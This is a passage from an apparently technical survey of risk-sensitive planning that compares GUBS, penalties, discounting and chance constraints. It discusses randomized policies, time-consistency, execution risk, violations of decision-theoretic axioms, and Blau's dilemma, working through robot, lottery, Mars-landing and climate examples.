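Suppose $U_{\max}-U_{\min}=1$. With $K=1$, the right-hand side is one half, and a policy that succeeds 51% of the time can beat one that always succeeds if its cost is low enough. Raising $K$ shrinks the difference in success probability that a lower cost can outweigh. Freire and Delgado compare a success probability of 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with 0.89 at a cost of 1. Many people would choose the second, but someone who prefers the first can set $K$ above 89. Because 0.89/0.90 = 89/90, the agent will then choose the first whatever the costs are.

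That last clause is the main difference from penalties and discounting, whose settings depend on the costs. The table shows what is required for each method to rank a 0.90 probability of success above 0.89. It assumes that the cheaper route costs 1, both routes incur their full cost at the start, and a dead end costs 1 per step.

| Method | Better route costs 1,000 | Better route costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
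| Penalty | $D$ above 99,900 | $D$ above 999,900 |
| Discounting | γ above about 0.99999 | γ above about 0.999999 |
| GUBS, range 1 | $K$ above 89 is enough | $K$ above 89 is enough |

Whether this is an advantage of GUBS depends on what the user wants. If a goal is worth a certain amount of money, the agent should give up when the cost passes that amount, and a penalty makes it do so. GUBS suits a user who wants to set in advance, for every problem the agent may meet, how much probability of success it may trade for lower cost.

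### The river experiment and later work

Freire and Delgado compared the three methods on a river grid 5 cells wide and 100 long. The agent starts on one bank, just above the waterfall, and its goal is on the other bank, level with the waterfall. Moves on land and on the bridge always work. In the water, the current carries the agent one cell downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the version. Each move costs 1, and the route over the bridge costs 201. Freire and Delgado used $u(C)=e^{-0.1C}$, which has a range of 1, and tried 83 values of $K$ from 0 to 30, 72 penalties from 1 to 10,000 and 16 discount factors.

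With $K = 1$, the agent reached the goal with probability above 0.96 in all three currents. The bridge was the best route only in the strongest current. In the two weaker currents, the three methods offered about the same trade-offs between cost and probability of success. In the strongest current, GUBS had a lower probability of success than the other two methods for the same cost.

Freire and Delgado's utility function, $e^{-0.1C}$, is risk-seeking, although they blame the results on its risk aversion. Its expected value is 0.57 for an even gamble between costs of 0 and 20, but only 0.37 for a certain cost of 10. The later *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) classifies it correctly. Replacing 0.1 with smaller numbers, which makes the function straighter, improved the results.

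The 2019 paper made the bank slippery, with a 1% chance of falling into the river at each step, so no route was certain to succeed. It compared GUBS (again with $K$ = 1) to a rule that maximizes the probability of success and uses cost only to break ties.

| River length | Rule | Probability of success | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Probability first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
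| 50 | GUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| 100 | Probability first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | GUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer river, GUBS lowers the probability of success by 0.2 percentage points and the cost by about a third. MAXPROB can never make this kind of trade.

### What GUBS costs

Under GUBS, the best action depends on how much the agent has already spent, even when the options ahead are the same. Suppose again that $u(C)=e^{-0.1C}$ and $K$ = 1, and that a traveler can choose between a safe path that costs 20 and a shortcut that costs 1 but leads to a dead end with probability 0.1. If the traveler has spent nothing, the safe path is worth 1.135 and the shortcut 1.714. If the traveler has already spent 30, the values are 1.007 and 0.941. The safe path becomes the better choice once the traveler has spent about 19.

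The policy has to store an action for every combination of state and past cost, which takes a lot of memory. Freire and colleagues found that a policy that could change at only five levels of past cost came close to the best one. Crispino and colleagues sample possible futures from the current state and choose one action at a time, which avoids storing a full policy but gives approximate answers.

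A more awkward consequence is that, because $u$ is bounded, an agent that has already spent a lot has little utility left to lose. After it has spent 100, everything it could still save is worth less than 0.00005, so with $K$ = 1 any gain in the probability of success above 0.00005 justifies any further cost. Freire and colleagues prove that, with an exponential $u$, there is always a level of spending beyond which the best policy puts the probability of success first. In their two river problems, this level was 44 and 123, and an agent that bad luck pushes past it will head for the bridge, however far away it is.

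GUBS also does not rank failed runs against each other. If every step outside the goal has a positive cost and a failed run never ends, every failed run has infinite total cost and therefore the same utility. In Crispino's version, this indifference is part of the definition.

Finally, Freire and colleagues say that the user must choose both $K$ and the shape of $u$, but few people could say whether reaching the airport matters 5 or 500 times as much as the difference between a free trip and an infinitely expensive one. Crispino's results let the user make an easier choice, which is the fraction α of the best achievable probability that the agent must keep. If $u$ has a range of 1, setting $K$ to at least $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ guarantees that fraction, so α = 0.95 requires a $K$ of at least 19. In the airport example, any $K$ above 998 rules out leaving two hours later, and a lower one may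 allow it, depending on $u$.

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) also treats policies with the highest probability of success as potentially too conservative, but it uses a chance constraint on failure instead of a bonus. With a limit of one in a million, the person at the river would walk well under 20 meters.

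## What does a planner do with the risk that a chance constraint allows?

A chance constraint lets a planner stop reducing risk once the risk is low enough, but it also removes any reason to reduce it further. If the limit is 5%, a planner that minimizes cost will choose a plan that fails 5% of the time over one that fails 1% of the time whenever the riskier plan has a lower cost, even though the engineer may have meant 5% as the worst tolerable case.

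### Where the risk goes

The most efficient plan usually runs up against a limit. Ono and colleagues' aircraft planner has to avoid a storm and a no-fly zone, and they note that the shortest path passes close to both. Their planner also chooses where along the flight to take the risk, which they call risk allocation. Suppose the total allowance is 1%, and each 0.1% of risk saves 0.8 minutes near the storm but only 0.2 minutes near the no-fly zone. Splitting the allowance equally saves 5 minutes, while taking all the risk near the storm saves 8.

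*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) measures how much of the risk it is allowed a planner uses. The planner, RAlph, controls a robot that collects gold in a maze where traps can destroy it. In the smallest maze, 1,000 test runs per setting gave these results.

| Risk allowance | Share of runs that failed | Average payoff |
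|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.094 | 46.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 52.4 |

In a larger maze, the robot had a risk allowance of 0.10 but failed in only 0.1% of runs. The allowance barely raised the average payoff, from 281.2 with an allowance of zero to 281.7. So a planner takes risk only when doing so improves the result, but it will accept a lot of risk for a small improvement if the limit permits it.

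### Tossing a coin between two plans

Sometimes no single plan carries exactly the allowed risk. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver with two paths to a goal. Path A has a cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure, while path B has a cost of 10 and a 1.5% chance of failure. If the limit is 1%, B is too risky, so the best single choice is A.

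The driver can lower the average cost below that of A by tossing a fair coin and taking A on heads and B on tails. The average cost is then 15 and the probability of failure is exactly 1%, which satisfies the constraint. Over 1,000 trips, the coin toss saves 5,000 units of cost compared with always taking A, but causes 10 failures instead of 5.

With one chance constraint, a planner never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies. Each policy is a point on a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. Choosing between two policies with a biased coin can give any point on the line segment between them, depending on the bias, and mixing more policies fills in the area that these segments enclose. The lowest-cost point for a given risk lies on the lower edge of that area, where every point on a straight segment is a mixture of the two policies at its ends. The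 same argument in more dimensions shows that a planner with $K$ constraints needs at most $K+1$ policies.

The table shows three of their examples. In each, the safer plan is also the best one available without a coin.

| Problem | Limit | Safer plan | Riskier plan | Probability of riskier plan | Average cost of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths | 1% | Risk 0.5%, cost 20 | Risk 1.5%, cost 10 | 0.50 | 15 |
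| Grid with obstacles | 2% | Risk 0.64%, cost 130.8 | Risk 2.28%, cost 98.7 | 0.83 | 104.2 |
| Mars landing | 0.1% | Risk 0.016%, cost 645.5 | Risk 0.574%, cost 641.0 | 0.151 | 644.8 |

On the grid, the coin shortens the average path by a fifth, but on 83% of its runs the robot takes a route that breaks the limit. The trade is harder to defend in the Mars example, where the mixture reduces the distance the rover has to drive after landing by about 0.1% but makes a failed landing six times as likely. Few mission managers would want that. The planner chooses it because the limit allows a risk of 0.1%, and nothing in the problem rewards a lower risk of 0.016%.

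Ono and colleagues concede that choosing a landing site at random may sound unrealistic. They suggest imagining 1,000 vehicles, of which 999 must land safely. The best plan then sends 849 to the first site and 151 to the second, with no random choice. With a single vehicle, the risk is 0.1% for someone who doesn't know which site was chosen, but 0.574%, nearly six times the limit, for someone who knows it was the second.

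Randomizing between policies helps only when no deterministic policy does as well as the mixture. It lowered the cost in 37 of 200 path-planning problems with randomly placed obstacles, often only slightly.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a similar result for a stricter kind of constraint. From every safe state, the robot must stay safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Some optimal policy then chooses between at most two actions in each state by tossing a biased coin, and both the actions and the bias depend on the state. If $\alpha=0$, a deterministic policy is enough.

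In their numerical example, a point has to travel past several dangerous regions to a goal, and its reward increases as it gets closer. With violations in 17% of runs, the best deterministic policy they found always went around the regions and earned an average of 0.87. The coin-flipping policy earned 1.83 by sometimes going through the gap in the middle and otherwise taking a wider detour to compensate. The advantage disappeared at a violation probability of about 22%, where a deterministic policy could go through the gap every time.

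### The safe-so-far flag

Computing the best policy under a joint constraint is awkward because a step's effect on the constraint depends on the past. If the run has already left the safe region, leaving it again changes nothing. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solve this by adding one bit of memory to the state. The flag $b$ starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good when the run first leaves the safe region $A$:

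$$b_{k+1}=b_k\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_{k+1}\in A].$$

After the last step $N$, the flag is 1 if the whole run was safe, so its average is the probability of safety. (The flag does the same job as the automaton modes described earlier, with just two modes.)

The next step is to replace the constraint with a reward. For a number $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, the planner minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]-\lambda\Pr(\text{safe throughout}).$$

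A run that ends with $b=1$ earns $\lambda$, which therefore acts as a price on failure. Backward induction can now find the best policy for a given $\lambda$:

$$J_N(x,b)=\ell_N(x)-\lambda b,\qquad J_k(x,b)=\min_u\big\{\ell_k(x,u)+\mathbb{E}\,J_{k+1}(x',b')\big\}.$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the cost of step $k$, $u$ is the action, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the next state and flag. Increasing $\lambda$ never increases the resulting policy's risk or decreases its cost, so the planner can find the right value by bisection. It starts with an interval that contains the right $\lambda$ and tries the midpoint. If the resulting policy is too risky, it keeps the upper half, and otherwise the lower half.

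For the two paths, the interval runs from 0 to the safest policy's extra cost divided by its safety margin, or $(20-10)/(0.995-0.99)=2000$. The paths tie at the midpoint, $\lambda=1000$. If each failure counts as a cost of 1000, A costs 20 + 5 = 25 and B costs 10 + 15 = 25. The planner chooses B below 1000 and A above it. No value of $\lambda$ produces a single path with a risk of exactly 1%, so the planner ends with one policy from each side and mixes them. It chooses A with probability $(0.99-0.985)/(0.995-0.985)=0.5$, the same as the fair coin earlier.

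The exact method avoids leaving allowed risk unused, as planners based on Boole's inequality do. In one test, where the lowest-cost states lay inside the forbidden region and the required probability of safety was 0.6, its policy had a cost of 4122, compared with 5822 for a planner based on the inequality. But the unused risk also acts as an unplanned safety margin, so an engineer who switches to the exact method and keeps the same threshold should expect more failures.

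### What happens after a violation

Once the flag is 0, the run can no longer receive $\lambda$. The planner then minimizes cost for the rest of the run, as though the constraint had never existed. If the planner were maximizing the probability of success, every action after a violation would be equally good, but under a chance constraint it will violate the constraint further to reduce cost even slightly.

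Schmid and colleagues tested this with a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed, drifts at random and incurs a cost that grows with its distance from a target. They compared their policy with one from an earlier method that penalizes every step outside the safe region. Both policies kept the vehicle safe with probability 0.9. When the vehicle strayed into the forbidden area, it left as fast as possible under the earlier policy but drove on through under the new one, since it had already lost the reward for safety. The new policy's average cost was 7260, compared with 7580 for the earlier one.

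Their second example is a fishery. The aim is to catch as much as possible in 100 time steps while ensuring, with probability at least 0.75, that the reservoir always holds at least 13 units of fish. Below that level, the population almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. When a collapse looks likely, the optimal policy catches whatever is left. The policy with a penalty for every step below 13 units protects the fish until near the end, then crashes the population because few steps remain to be penalized. The optimal policy catches 130.13 units on average, compared with 121.69 for the other policy.

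Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They write that the formulation suits systems that return to the same starting state after every run, repeat indefinitely, and have constraints that no longer matter after a violation. A game that restarts after each loss would meet these conditions, but a fishery would not, because fish lost in one season reduce the stock at the start of the next.

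A penalty $\lambda$ for every unsafe step isn't a reliable solution either. Suppose that, over three steps, one policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe, while another becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$. If the policies are otherwise equal, the planner chooses the second, even though it is twice as likely to fail.

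Many planners, such as RAlph, avoid the question by assuming that the run ends at the first failure. Ayton and Williams (2018) say in *Vulcan* that this assumption lets them avoid discussing how an agent should act after a failure. The assumption is reasonable for a submarine that sinks, but not for a robot that can keep driving after entering a place it should have avoided.

The allowance can also lead a planner to choose violations deliberately. Suppose a robot carries samples between two hospital buildings and may enter a playground on at most 5% of its trips. Its usual path takes 5 minutes, but on 5% of days the path floods and the only permitted route is a 60-minute detour. Crossing the playground always takes 2 minutes. A crossing saves 3 minutes on a dry day and 58 on a flooded one, so the fastest plan that meets the constraint is to cross on every flooded day and take the usual path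 otherwise. This uses the full 5% allowance and cuts the average trip from 7.75 minutes to 4.85. The robot enters the playground by design whenever the path floods, though a parent who reads "at most 5%" might imagine a robot that tries to stay out and occasionally fails.

### Squander or save

If the planner applies the same 5% limit again on the morning of a flood, the robot has to take the detour. The limit now forbids the plan that was optimal the night before, even though the planner had accounted for everything that has happened since. A planning problem is time-consistent if plans that are optimal at the start remain optimal when the planner solves the rest of the problem later. Problems with fixed-limit chance constraints don't have this property.

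Haviv published a well-known example of the problem in 1996. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a numerical version. A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1, then either squanders the money or saves it. The person wants to maximize satisfaction while keeping the probability of bankruptcy at most 0.3.

| Situation | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
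|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Won | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lost | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lost | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

Without coin tosses, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and its average satisfaction is 14. If the person wins and then applies the limit of 0.3 again, they have to save, because squandering leads to certain bankruptcy. Someone who expected this change of mind would plan to save in both cases, which lowers the average satisfaction to 12.

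A fixed limit can also become impossible to meet. With a limit of 0.19, saving in both cases is acceptable at the start because the total risk is 0.185. But after a loss, even saving carries a risk of 0.20. Nine times out of ten, the person would follow the plan and then find that no permitted choice remains.

The opposite error is to give the planner a new risk allowance every time it runs. The total risk then grows with each new plan, as it did for the car whose hasty maneuvers each passed the safety filter.

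### Updating the allowance

The usual remedy is to track how much risk remains. Ayton and Williams use the term execution risk for the probability that a policy will later enter a failure state, given what has happened so far. It is 1 in a failure state and elsewhere the average of its values in the possible next states. A planner can therefore calculate how much risk it may still take after each outcome without exceeding the original limit.

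Brázdil and colleagues illustrate this with an allowance of 0.6 and an action that destroys the robot with probability 0.5. If $r$ is the execution risk after surviving, the total risk is $0.5+0.5r$. This stays within 0.6 only if $r\le 0.2$, so a robot that survives the action has to continue with an allowance of 0.2. If it kept the allowance of 0.6, the total risk could reach 0.8.

Chow and Pavone derive a general rule. Let $r_k$ be the allowance at step $k$, and $R(x_k)$ the plan's execution risk in state $x_k$. The next allowance is

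$$r_{k+1}=r_k+R(x_{k+1})-R(x_k),$$

so the allowance changes by as much as the plan's own risk does. The lottery plan starts with a risk of 0.28 and an allowance of 0.3. After a win, the risk rises to 1 and the allowance to 1.02, which permits squandering. After a loss, the risk falls to 0.20 and the allowance to 0.22, which permits only saving. The person then has no reason to abandon the original plan. (Chow and Pavone print saving in both cases as the solution, with a value of 12, but this is a slip. Squandering after a win satisfies their constraint and has a value of 14.)

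This makes the planner consistent, though it may not satisfy anyone who disliked the plan. An allowance of 1.02 sets no limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The winner is certain to go bankrupt, and the rule allows this because the person might have lost the lottery and would then have been careful.

Updating also requires good estimates of future risk, which are hard to get in large problems. RAlph learns its estimates from experience and gives no formal guarantee, although its measured risk stayed within the allowance in the published tests. An earlier method that searches without learning did much worse. In one maze, with an allowance of 0.10, it failed in 65% of runs because it was too slow to find a good plan in the time available.

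### Letting the limit depend on the reward

Ayton and Williams object to a constant limit for another reason. They imagine an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. With a low limit, it stays far from obstacles even if the most interesting samples are next to them. With a high one, it goes close to obstacles for samples that are barely better. They replace the constant with a risk-bounding function $\Delta$, which sets the highest acceptable risk for each expected reward:

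$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\Delta\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]\big).$$

The function never falls as the reward rises, and it flattens out, so that each further unit of reward justifies less additional risk.

Suppose the limit on risk is 0.0005 times the expected reward, capped at 0.05. A plan with reward 40 and risk 0.005 is acceptable, but one with reward 42 and risk 0.04 is not, because its limit is 0.021. Under a constant limit of 0.05, the planner would have chosen the second plan, taking eight times the risk for two more units of reward. A plan with reward 90 and risk 0.04 is acceptable because its limit is 0.045.

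However, the function limits total risk regardless of how much reward the last bit of risk adds. A plan with reward 42 and risk 0.02 also passes, and the planner prefers it to the first plan even though it takes four times the risk for the same two units. The limit also makes unrelated parts of a plan depend on each other. If the vehicle can expect better samples in one possible future, the function lets it take more risk in another. Their algorithm, Vulcan, avoids this by checking each possible history separately against a stricter condition. In problems small enough to compute the best policy, the stricter condition reduced the reward by a few percent on average.

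A planner can also examine the trade-off before setting a limit. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, study decisions such as a maintenance schedule with a fixed budget of crew-hours. They estimate the full distribution of total resource use for each of a finite set of strategies, because the probability of exceeding the budget can't be split into separate contributions from each stage. They then vary the allowed probability of exceeding the budget and plot the best outcome at each level. A mission manager with a similar curve for the Mars landing would see how little the last part of the allowed risk improves the outcome, and could choose a lower limit.

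### Does it help to forbid coin tosses?

People are more likely to reject the coin toss than any other feature of these plans, and a planner can easily rule it out. Ayton and Williams give practical reasons to do so. Deterministic policies are easier to interpret and repeat, and work they cite argues that randomized policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents.

Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* that a deterministic policy can be worse than a randomized one by any amount. In the example of the two paths, if path A cost 2 million instead of 20, a fair coin would save an average of about 1 million per trip. In the lottery example, randomizing raises the average satisfaction from 14 to 17.75. The person saves after a win and squanders with probability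 0.64 after a loss. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes planning harder. Ayton and Williams note that an algorithm can find the best randomized policy in time polynomial in the size of the model, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-complete.

Moreover, a ban on randomizing stops the planner from tossing a coin, but the plan can still depend on chance events in the environment. Suppose the first traffic light on the way to the two paths is red half the time and has no effect on either path. The rule "take B if the light is red, otherwise A" requires no randomness from the planner, yet it has an average cost of 15 and a risk of 1%, the same as the coin toss. If the engineer leaves the traffic light out of the model, the best deterministic plan has a cost of 20 again. Under the ban, the plan therefore depends on whether the model happens to include an irrelevant chance event.

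Floods and lottery wins work the same way, except that they also affect the value of the choices. The hospital robot's plan is deterministic, and the robot is certain to enter the playground on flooded days. In all these cases, people object to letting a low risk in one situation offset a high risk in another. To prevent that, the engineer has to limit the risk in each situation separately.

### Imposing the limit again at every state

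Shen and colleagues' constraint, which applies from every safe state, and the nested formulas of Continuing PCTL are both limits of this kind. Such a limit blocks the traffic-light rule, because path B has a risk of 1.5% once the light is red. But it still allows the planner to choose a path by tossing its own coin, because the limit in each state applies to the average risk over the toss. To ensure that no choice exceeds the limit, the engineer has to impose it at every state and forbid randomization.

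Together, the two measures raise the cost of the two-path problem from 15 to 20. They also make the hospital robot take the detour on every flooded day, which brings its average time to 7.75 minutes, and reduce the lottery player's satisfaction to 12. These losses seem acceptable if the limit is supposed to protect someone on each occasion, such as the children in the playground on a flooded day, but wasteful if only the total number of failures matters, as with a fleet of cheap probes.

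Even with a limit at every state, the risk over a long run can be much higher than α. Shen and colleagues look only $T$ steps ahead, because a system with unbounded disturbances can't stay safe forever with a given probability. Their condition also applies only in safe states, so it places no limit on a robot that has left the safe region until the robot returns. It applies again after the return, whereas Schmid and colleagues' flag stays at 0 for the rest of the run.

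The other difficulty is feasibility. Bad luck can lead to a state where every option is too risky, as in the lottery example with a limit of 0.19, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may not detect this in advance. It then needs a fallback. RAlph replaces the limit with the lowest risk it can find and plans again, which keeps the robot moving but means that the original limit is not guaranteed to hold.

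With an allowance of zero, a planner can't offset a high risk in one situation with a low risk in another. Brázdil and colleagues show how this can limit a robot in a small maze, where its moves sometimes slip sideways and the only way to the gold passes a trap. A zero allowance forbids the robot from stepping toward the gold, because it might slip into the trap. With some tuning, RAlph found the only policy that works, in which the robot circles through four safe cells, incurring a small penalty for each step, until a random slip pushes it past the trap.

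## Is a probability threshold consistent with rational choice under risk?

The coin tosses and planned trespasses of the previous section all follow from the rule of choosing the option with the highest reward among those that fail with probability at most 5%. Decision theorists test such rules against axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent whose preferences satisfy all of these axioms behaves as if it were maximizing an expected utility. The 5% rule violates two of them, continuity and independence. Violating continuity hardly matters in practice, but violating independence can make an agent turn down free information about the danger it is in.

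### Continuity and independence

As Wakker (1988) explains in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, continuity means that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after a small enough chance of disaster is added to it.

Suppose one option has a risk of exactly 5% and a reward of 10, and another has no risk and a reward of 1. Under a 5% limit on risk, the agent takes the reward of 10. Now add a one-in-a-million chance that this option turns into certain failure. Its risk rises to 5.000095%, and the agent switches to the reward of 1. Any nonzero chance, however small, would have the same effect. Engineers can tolerate this sensitivity, because every sharp threshold has it, including speed limits, and nobody can estimate a robot's risk to six decimal places.

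The independence axiom concerns options that an agent gets only with some probability. Suppose you prefer X to Y and must pick one before a coin toss. On heads you get your pick, and on tails you get a third thing, Z, whichever you picked. The axiom requires you to still pick X, because your pick matters only on heads, and then you would rather have X.

Suppose option A has no risk and a reward of 1, and option B has a 6% risk and a reward of 10. Option Z is to do nothing, which has no risk and no reward.

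| Option | Risk | Average reward | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 6% | 10 | No |
| A on heads, nothing on tails | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B on heads, nothing on tails | 3% | 5 | Yes |

The agent chooses A over B, but it chooses B when a coin toss decides whether it must carry out its choice. The toss halves the total risk without making B itself any safer. If the coin lands heads, the agent must carry out the option it had refused as too dangerous.

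The agent's preference can also reverse toward the safer option. If C has a risk of 4% and a reward of 10, and D has a risk of 1% and a reward of 8, the agent prefers C. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the agent gets the option it chose (heads) or one with a risk of 8% (tails). The overall risk is then 6% if it chose C and 4.5% if it chose D, and only the second is within the limit. The agent therefore gives up reward on heads because of a danger it would face only on tails. Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty*, attribute both kinds of reversal to the fact that, under a chance constraint, avoiding failure in one state of the world changes how much the agent needs to avoid it in another.

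Maximizing the probability of success satisfies both axioms because it maximizes the expected value of a two-valued utility. Breaking ties by cost violates continuity but satisfies independence, because mixing two options with a common third shrinks the difference in their success probabilities but never reverses it. The person who walks 10,000 meters to a bridge to avoid a negligible risk of drowning therefore breaks fewer axioms than the person with a 5% limit. The axioms require only that choices be consistent with one another, so foolish choices can satisfy them.

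### The price that a limit implies

Under a fixed limit, no gain in reward, however large, can make up for the smallest excess of risk. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, points out that this contradicts both axioms, and that the economist Karl Borch had already observed that no utility function can represent such preferences. Arzac then asks what a consistent investor would do who cares only about average wealth $W$ and the probability of ruin, which means ending below a survival level $s$. By a result of Harry Markowitz, such an investor must rank portfolios by

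$$\mathbb{E}[W]-c\,\Pr(W<s),$$

where $c$ is a constant price on ruin. The investor may set any price but has to use the same one everywhere.

A limit also implies a price, but the price varies from problem to problem. In the coin-toss example of the previous section, it was 1,000 units per failure, the 10 units path B saves divided by the 0.01 of risk it adds. If path A cost 2 million units instead of 20, the same limit would imply a price of almost 200 million. If the cheapest path had a risk of only 0.5%, the limit would have no effect and the price would be zero, because the planner would accept no extra cost to make that path safer.

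Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, show that a chance constraint can imply a very low value for avoiding failure. One design meets its safety constraints with exactly the required probability, and another costs a penny more and always meets them. A chance-constrained planner rejects the second design, although it is better, and the engineer may never hear of it. If the required probability is 0.95, this choice saves a penny by accepting a 5% risk, which values avoiding a failure at less than 20 cents. The same planner would also reject a third design that costs a million dollars less than the first but has a 5.1% risk, which values avoiding a failure at more than a billion dollars.

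Their calculation for a beam illustrates the same point. The engineer wants the lightest beam that, with a given probability, bends no more than a set distance under load. The optimal width doesn't depend on the material's density. But if the beam is part of an aircraft wing, extra width requires more fuel in a dense material than in a light one, so one would expect the density to affect how much safety the engineer chooses. Because the width stays the same, the implied price of failure rises in proportion to the density.

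If all failures are equally bad, a uniform limit is wasteful when preventing a failure costs more in one place than in another. Suppose two warehouses operate at the same 1% limit, and preventing one more failure a year would cost 1,000 in the first and 100,000 in the second. If the first warehouse had one fewer failure a year and the second had one more, total failures would stay the same and the company would save 99,000. The uniform limit rules out this exchange because the second warehouse would exceed 1%. Whether the exchange should be allowed depends on who suffers the failures, since the workers in the second warehouse might reasonably object.

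A fixed limit can even select an option that no constant price would. Arzac gives three portfolios as an example.

| Portfolio | Probability of ruin | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Riskiest | 0.75 | 1.12 |

With a limit of 0.6, an investor picks the middle portfolio. But the safest portfolio beats it when the price of ruin is above 0.40, and the riskiest beats it when the price is below 0.75. Every price falls into at least one of those ranges, so the middle portfolio is never best. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two gives the same probability of ruin as the middle portfolio and an average wealth of 1.005. Arzac proves that this can't happen when returns are jointly normal and the average returns exceed the survival level. Much of the practical work on chance constraints assumes normal distributions, which may help explain why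 the problem gets little attention.

### Blau's dilemma

*The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (Avriel and Williams, 1970) defines the expected value of perfect information as the extra profit a planner could expect from knowing the uncertain outcomes in advance, which is an upper bound on the value of any survey or test. Free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the agent can ignore it. But *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example with a chance constraint in which sample information has negative value and perfect information has an even lower value.

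A small example shows the same pattern. An act earns 100, but in one state of the world, which has probability 4%, it also breaks a safety limit. Doing nothing earns 0. If the constraint allows a 5% risk, the agent may act, and it earns 100. If the agent instead learns the state before choosing, and the constraint applies to the risk given that knowledge, then acting in the bad state carries a 100% risk. The agent must do nothing in that state, so its average reward falls to 96.

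Partial information gives an intermediate result. Suppose a sensor detects the bad state half the time and never gives a false alarm. The agent has to stop if the alarm sounds, but may act if it doesn't, because the risk is then about 2%.

| What the agent learns | Average reward | Value of the information | Probability of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | – | 4% |
| The sensor's reading | 98 | −2 | 2% |
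| The state | 96 | −4 | 0 |

The last column suggests that the sensor makes the agent safer but lowers its reward by 100 for each failure avoided. Anyone who thinks a failure is worse than that should want the sensor on. But if the planner can choose, it will leave the sensor off, because its objective contains only the reward and it satisfies its constraint either way. An engineer who adds a hazard detector to such a robot may find that the robot avoids using it.

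Schmidt and colleagues worry about the same effect in climate policy, where governments want to keep warming below 2°C with some probability. In their example, the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases is 2, 3 or 4, each with probability one third, and the risk allowance is 50%. A weak policy keeps warming below the target only if the sensitivity is 2, a medium policy also does so at 3, and a strict policy always does. If the policies cost 1, 2 and 6, the medium policy is the cheapest that meets the constraint without further research, with a risk of one third. If scientists find out the sensitivity first, governments need the weak policy at 2, the medium at 3 and the strict at 4, at an average cost of 3. The research makes the plan more expensive, so a planner that looks only at cost would cancel the research.

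### Does the constraint apply before or after the information arrives?

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, distinguished Blau's claim that perfect information can be worth less than a sample from his claim that both can have a negative value. They complained that Blau had "only adumbrated" how his philosophical objections bore on chance constraints. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, made a broader criticism. They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner pays a stated cost to correct a shortfall. A recourse model for the heating-oil company would set a price for emergency oil instead of limiting the chance of running out. They argued that the two kinds of model can be mathematically equivalent without being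 economically equivalent, found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, tried to restore the usual properties of the value of information by giving the planner a utility function, and with that function it had them. LaValle (1987), in his *Response*, objected that adding the utility function replaced the chance-constrained problem with a different one, so the result did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan, in a *Response* of his own, gave a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information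 under a chance constraint.

LaValle's main objection seems right. Replacing the limit with a trade-off may well be an improvement, but anyone who does so concedes that the limit was the problem. The better defense is to change when the limit applies. Schmidt and colleagues describe a version that Eisner, Kaplan and Soden called a total probability constraint in 1971. It limits the probability of failure averaged over everything the agent might learn. Any plan that was available without the information is still available with it, so information can't make the agent worse off. In the small case above, the agent sees that the state is the bad one and acts anyway, so the total risk is still 4% and the reward is still 100.

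That agent knowingly breaks the safety limit. The climate example is worse. Governments that learn the sensitivity is 4 can stop reducing emissions altogether, because warming would have stayed below the target if the sensitivity had been 2 or 3. Their average cost falls from 2 to 1, and the total risk is still one third. Schmidt and colleagues call this a questionable recommendation because it violates consequentialism, the principle that only present and future outcomes should affect a choice.

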